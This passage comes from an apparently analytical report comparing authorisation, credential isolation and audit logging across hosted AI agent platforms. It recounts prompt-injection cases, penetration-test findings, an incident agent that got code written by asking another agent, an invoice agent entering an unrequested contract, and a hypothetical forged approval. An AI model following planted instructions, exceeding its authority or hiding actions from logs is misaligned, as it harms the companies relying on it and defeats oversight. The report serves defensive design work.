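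The records also take some setup. AgentCore logs its policy decisions to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service. Since September 2025, AWS (2025) has also let customers send a log of Gateway calls to CloudWatch or to storage. CloudTrail, the company's main audit log, does not capture individual Gateway requests unless the customer sets this up and pays for it, according to AWS's *Enable CloudTrail data event logging for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway resources*. Even then, these requests never appear in CloudTrail's built-in event history, AWS notes elsewhere.

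Even then, AWS removes the contents of requests and responses from these entries, according to its *Understanding Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway CloudTrail events*. That protects customers' data, but CloudTrail might show that an agent called the cancellation tool without showing which order it cancelled. To identify the order, the shop would need another log, such as the order system's own.

| Question | Component | On by default? | Who can weaken it |
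|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own identity | AgentCore Identity | Yes, for agents that AgentCore runs | Developers who have the agent use a person's credential |
| 2. Credentials out of reach | Token vault | No, the customer has to store credentials there | Developers whose code receives the tokens |
| 3. Calls decided outside the model | Gateway with a policy engine | No, but it normally enforces once attached | Anyone who may update the Gateway or its policies |
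| 4. Independent check | The customer's own scans | No | Whoever runs the scans |
| 5. Protected record | CloudTrail and CloudWatch | Policy decisions yes, CloudTrail entries for requests no | Whoever controls the logging settings and the storage |

These are AWS's descriptions of its own product, and the pages report no tests of whether an agent could get round the controls.

### Seven requirements and three configurations

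Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements for authorising agents from their review, then rate three configurations against them. The first is a company's own tool server, which uses the Model Context Protocol and OAuth tokens. The second is Bedrock Agents, another AWS product. The third is an imagined workflow in which one company's agent hands a task to another company's agent. They based the ratings on specifications and platform documentation, not on audits of live systems.

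| Requirement | What it demands | Tool server | Bedrock Agents | Two companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Every action leads back through a verified chain of principals | Partial | Substantial | None |
| Explicit delegation | Delegated authority names its operations, resources, period and purpose | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Attenuation | No agent passes on more authority than it received | None | None | None |
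| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what an agent may learn by combining permitted calls | None | None | None |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends when the task ends or someone cancels it | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Runtime enforcement | An independent control can refuse or change each call | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Audit | Records resist tampering and lead back to a person | Partial | Substantial | None |

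In Bedrock Agents, each agent runs under a service role, an AWS account identity with its own permissions and short-lived credentials. AWS allows or denies every call based on the action and the resource. This check runs outside the model, but it doesn't take into account the task the agent is doing.

The role identifies the agent but not the person behind the request. Attribution requires a chain that reaches a human, so "substantial" is a generous grade for it. Such gaps seem to be common. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. Surapani and colleagues cite this figure with a warning about vendors' statistics.

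Bedrock Agents also has no way to narrow authority between collaborating agents. One agent has permission to call another, and the second can then use whatever its own role allows. The shop's test helper would have all 40 rights of its role instead of just the two it needs.

The grade for audit is also open to question. Surapani and colleagues rate AWS's logs "substantial" and the tool server's logs only "partial", although each set of logs has a single custodian, which for the first is AWS itself. For Bedrock Agents, as for AgentCore, the customer has to select the detailed events to record, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. A company that keeps the default settings therefore gets a less detailed record than the grade suggests.

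According to Surapani and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Vertex AI can both identify which agent is calling, but neither represents the person the agent is working for. Azure gives the agent a managed identity with permissions attached to its role, and Vertex AI ties a separate OAuth credential to each tool. Surapani and colleagues did not rate either platform against the seven requirements.

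They argue that the shared gaps all arise because messages between components carry a credential but not a task. For a single agent with a fixed set of tools inside one company, they would put attribution, enforcement and audit first, the areas where Bedrock Agents does best. The other requirements become urgent once agents start delegating to one another.

### Where a gate has to stand

The gate's position determines what information it has about a call. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that summarises a user's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address, and the assistant proposes to do so.

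- A guard next to the model sees the proposed email, but not that the idea came from the invitation. A helper that sends email by another route also bypasses it.
- A check at the email service sees a valid token and an external recipient. It has to allow this message or refuse all external email.
- A guard in the software that coordinates the agent can track where each piece of text came from, so it can refuse this email and allow others. It can't stop calls that go around it.

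No single position offers both the necessary information and full coverage, so they recommend using at least two. AgentCore's Gateway sits between the agent and its tools. It has access to the details of each call and earlier events in the session, but its documented rules do not track where a value came from. The shop could use a session rule to block external email once the agent has opened an invitation, but this would also block legitimate replies.

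Surapani and colleagues think the strongest available arrangement would combine the tool server's detailed scopes, Bedrock Agents' identity and logging, and an independent gate that examines each call's arguments. AgentCore's policy engine now provides part of that gate. The researchers' checklist for companies about to deploy an agent includes two questions they expect most companies to have trouble with: whether any permission depends on the model being truthful about its intentions, and whether two permitted tools could together disclose more than the task requires.

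### What Anthropic asks for and what Claude Cowork enforces

*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026), a guide dated 17 July by Anthropic's deputy security chief, sets out seven requirements for any environment in which agents run and explains how the company's own office assistant, Claude Cowork, meets each one.

| Requirement | What Claude Cowork does |
|---|---|
| Identity comes from the company's login system | Employees sign in through it, and some plans let administrators set permissions by group |
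| The company approves each data connection | An administrator enables a connection, then each user authorises their own account |
| Administrators can limit individual actions | They can, for example, allow drafts but no sending, or reads but no deletions |
| The agent's environment holds no production credentials | In remote sessions, a proxy outside the sandbox adds them to outgoing requests |
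| The agent can reach only approved addresses | In remote sessions, all traffic passes through a proxy that the sandbox cannot change |
| Activity goes to the company's own monitoring system | A stream of tool calls, once an administrator has configured a destination |
| There is an off switch for the whole company | One setting disconnects every user's data connections, including in active sessions |

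Cowork protects credentials better than AgentCore does, because the token never enters the sandbox. This protection applies only to remote sessions, however. Cowork's desktop app can work directly with local files, the browser and the screen, and an employee's browser may be logged in to most of the company's systems.

Removing an action from an agent's tool list reliably blocks it as long as the agent has no other way to perform it. Clinton writes that an agent will never attempt an action that isn't on its list, but he warns that Claude Code or Claude's browser extension could delete a production resource through an engineer's command line or browser.

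Record-keeping is Cowork's weakest point. As of July 2026, its activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs or in its Compliance API, the interface through which companies retrieve records. An administrator can set up a stream that records each tool call with its parameters, outcome and user. By default, the stream also includes the text of employees' prompts, so a company should decide who may read them before switching it on.

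Clinton and OpenAI disagree about agent identity. OpenAI advises giving agents identities distinct from those of employees and tied to a user and a task. Clinton considers accountability clear when an agent has its own account for a single job or uses the credentials of an employee who is present. He considers it ambiguous in between, when an agent carries someone's delegated identity into systems that person isn't watching. A delegated token that names both the agent and the person would at least record who was involved, but his objection still has some force because the token wouldn't show whether the person supervised the agent.

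### An agent that borrowed another agent's rights

Clinton also describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to technical emergencies. It could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report. In November 2025, Anthropic replaced the agent's model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an emergency, the agent found the cause of the fault before the responsible person arrived. It then asked another agent on Slack, which could write code, for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live.

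Clinton thinks the episode shows that the controls worked, since the only risky step still needed human review. He also sensibly concludes that companies should limit access and not rely on what today's model seems able to do. But the agent's list of permissions no longer covered everything it could cause to happen. It had no right to write code, but it could get code written by posting a request that another agent accepted. The second agent used its own rights, as a collaborator in Bedrock Agents would. If the second agent had also been allowed to deploy, nothing in the first agent's settings would have prevented a release.

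Anthropic had rated this agent's exposure to untrusted content as none, because it read only internal logs and messages. Other companies should be careful about copying that assessment, because logs often contain text that outsiders supplied, such as the web address a visitor typed.

### OpenAI's five principles

OpenAI's guide asks companies to treat agents as identifiable actors, limit their authority to the task, treat whatever agents read as untrustworthy, enforce boundaries while recording actions, and plan each deployment around where the agent runs and what it can reach. In its main example, an agent that pays invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and amount are within its limits, but renewing means entering a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A payment limit can't detect this, so OpenAI recommends independent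 approval for new commitments.

The guide also introduces a useful measure, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to decide. For the shop's maintenance agent, this is a bad branch in a copied repository if the agent works behind a gateway like Terok's, but a faulty checkout on the live site if it holds the deployment credential.

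On most points, OpenAI's advice agrees with the case for controls outside the model. A second model that reviews actions should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Services should check authority where the effect occurs. A company needs to be able to both stop an agent and cancel its tokens, because stopping the agent does not cancel tokens it has already passed on, and work in progress can continue after a token is cancelled. The audit record should connect the person who started the work with the agent, the task, the action and its result.

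Integrity monitoring gets less attention. OpenAI's guide lists tampering with controls and records among the failures to test for and recommends a new review after significant changes, but it does not assign anyone to compare the running controls with an approved copy. Customers should find out what evidence a provider can supply for the controls it operates, but the guide does not describe what OpenAI supplies for its own hosted agents.

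OpenAI's products and practices only partly match these principles. Codex lets administrators enforce some limits, but it acts as its user and does not keep credentials out of reach. The guide also advises against shared credentials like those OpenAI's own agents misused in July.

### A comparison by a competitor

Benkovich and Valkov (2026), in *Agyn*, compare their open-source platform of the same name with AgentCore, Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic's hosted service for developers) and two other platforms. In their table, only Agyn has all seven features. They chose the features, and some, such as whether customers can host the platform themselves, are not security properties. A dash means that support is partial or unknown. AgentCore has dashes for protecting credentials, isolating tool servers from one another and checking every connection by identity. They report no tests of any of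 the platforms.

Their remarks on Claude Managed Agents are still useful because little else compares it with other platforms. They say it has credential vaults and lists of permitted interfaces, neither of which is a default. Clinton adds that it controls outgoing traffic in the same way as Cowork. Both sources are interested parties, but with opposite interests, so the features they mention probably exist, though this doesn't show how well they work.

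Benkovich and Valkov also report that Google AX, an open-source system for running agents, does not isolate credentials. Vertex AI is a different product, so customers can infer little about it from this finding.

Agyn runs each tool server in a separate container, and only that container receives the secrets its tool needs. The process that communicates with the model never has those secrets, so a planted instruction cannot make the agent print them. Customers of any platform could ask for the same design.

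### Two penetration tests of commercial products

Documentation can't reveal mistakes in how a company built its platform. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that found such mistakes. The IBM researchers attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025, which they do not name.

The first product was an assistant that reads bug reports and proposes repairs. The testers worked on an isolated copy and had its source code, which saved them time. They found that a stranger who could only file a bug report could influence the assistant's proposed repairs and run commands on the computers that hosted it. From those computers, the testers could connect to the internet and reach storage that held copies of subscribed code repositories, not just the one they had started from.

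The second was a platform on which customers build their own agents. Its tools let customers run code in a container that did little to confine it. In one test, the model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging function ran code without involving the model. The container did not restrict outgoing connections and still held certificates and internal addresses. It also kept data between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

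Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protections they had relied on. The team behind the bug-report assistant treated a user's decision to start the agent as consent to everything it did. The team also filtered commands by comparing their text with lists, and relied on the monitoring already in place on its cloud systems. The monitoring raised no alarm because the malicious actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address. Any behaviour monitoring designed on the assumption that insiders are people has this weakness.

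Their recommendations fall under four headings:

- **Sandboxing.** Treat any code an agent runs as untrusted, give it few rights and restrict its outgoing connections.
- **Access control.** Decide on each use of a tool by considering the user, the owner of the data, its sensitivity and the task, since a fixed role is too coarse.
- **Checks on inputs and outputs.** Look for hidden instructions in what the agent reads, and for secrets in what it sends out.
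- **Logging.** Record the agent's own steps, which these systems did not always do, as well as its effects on the computer.

Two products are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are, and the paper does not report whether the developers have fixed them. But the tests show that formal reviews at a commercial developer can miss ordinary mistakes, such as a container with open internet access. A customer who reads that a platform runs agents in isolated containers should ask whether anyone outside the developer has tested the isolation.

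The researchers examined the code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in February 2026 to find out whether security had improved since 2025. OpenClaw had many more protections, but its main session ran outside a sandbox by default and could change the program's own settings and code. Its complicated permission rules also made mistakes more likely. OpenClaw is neither commercial nor hosted, so these findings are weak evidence of how the two tested products, or similar ones, have changed.

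### Whether the provider's log is independent

Suppose build 412 goes live without approval, but the provider's log contains an approval that the engineer denies giving. The agent may have forged the approval, someone at the shop may have used her account, or the provider's software may have logged it in error. If one company supplies the model, runs the harness and writes the log, it is investigating itself when it examines the third possibility, and it has a commercial reason to prefer the other two.

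A log kept by the platform provider can be well isolated from the agent but still depend on the provider. The provider's reviews and records can be incomplete or wrong even without dishonesty. Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests was incomplete, and outside investigators found false entries in OpenAI's transcripts.

AWS is in a somewhat different position because AgentCore can run agents built on other companies' models. In those cases, AWS has less at stake in how the model behaved, but it still operates the Gateway, the policy engine and the log, and its own software may be at fault.

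The simplest way for customers to reduce their dependence on the provider is to export records as they arise. CloudTrail can deliver entries to storage that the customer chooses, and Cowork can stream its tool calls to the customer's monitoring system. The provider cannot quietly change a copy that the customer already holds outside the provider's cloud. If an AWS customer keeps the log in AWS storage, however, AWS still holds the log. Exporting also cannot fix entries that the provider recorded incorrectly or left out.

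The shop can compare the provider's log with its own systems' records, and checking even a sample is useful. If the provider's log omits one tool call in 100, checking 300 randomly chosen calls from the shop's records has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one omission (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This works only for calls that reach a system with its own log. If an agent reads a public web page, for example, the shop might have no record of it.

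A more thorough solution is for the shop to run the last gate itself. OpenAI's guide describes hybrid arrangements in which a provider runs the agent but the customer runs the gateway between the agent and the customer's systems, even when a remote agent starts the request. The shop could hold the deployment credential in that gateway, apply its own rules there and log every release. The provider could then release nothing without leaving an entry in a log it does not control. The shop would have to maintain the gateway and keep it available.

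If an organization hosts the whole platform itself, as Agyn allows, the provider no longer keeps the records, but the organization has to trust its own administrators instead. Two records kept by different parties are better than either one alone, because anyone who wants to hide an action has to alter both.

Smaller companies may have no realistic choice but to rely on the provider. They can still specify in the contract which events the provider records, how long it keeps the records and how quickly it hands them over. They can test this before an incident by having an agent perform a known action and asking the provider for the complete record.

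### Grades for the hosted platforms

The grades use the same criteria as those for coding agents and frameworks, so a protection the customer has to switch on counts as "partly". They are based on what providers and reviewers have documented, and no independent tests support them.

Bedrock Agents gets the only "yes", because AWS checks permissions on every call, although it does not check whose order the agent is cancelling. On the fourth question, Bedrock Agents and AgentCore get a "partly" for checks that customers can add, and Claude Cowork gets one for settings that the agent's sandbox cannot change. OpenAI's guide describes responsibilities rather than the features of its hosted agents, so those agents have no grades.

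| Platform | 1. Own identity | 2. Credentials out of reach | 3. Calls decided outside the model | 4. Independent check of controls | 5. Protected, verifiable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | Partly: Surapani and colleagues, 2026 | Not assessed | Yes: Surapani and colleagues, 2026 | Partly: Prowler, undated | Partly: Surapani and colleagues, 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Partly: AWS, June 2026 | Partly: AWS, June 2026 | Partly: AWS, August 2026 | Partly: Trend Micro, undated | Partly: AWS, undated |
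| Microsoft Azure | Partly: Surapani and colleagues, 2026 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Google Vertex AI | Partly: Surapani and colleagues, 2026 | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Claude Cowork | No: Clinton, July 2026 | Partly: Clinton, July 2026 | Partly: Clinton, July 2026 | Partly: Clinton, July 2026 | Partly: Clinton, July 2026 |
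| Claude Managed Agents | Not assessed | Partly: Benkovich and Valkov, May 2026 | Partly: Clinton, July 2026 | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| OpenAI's hosted agents | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
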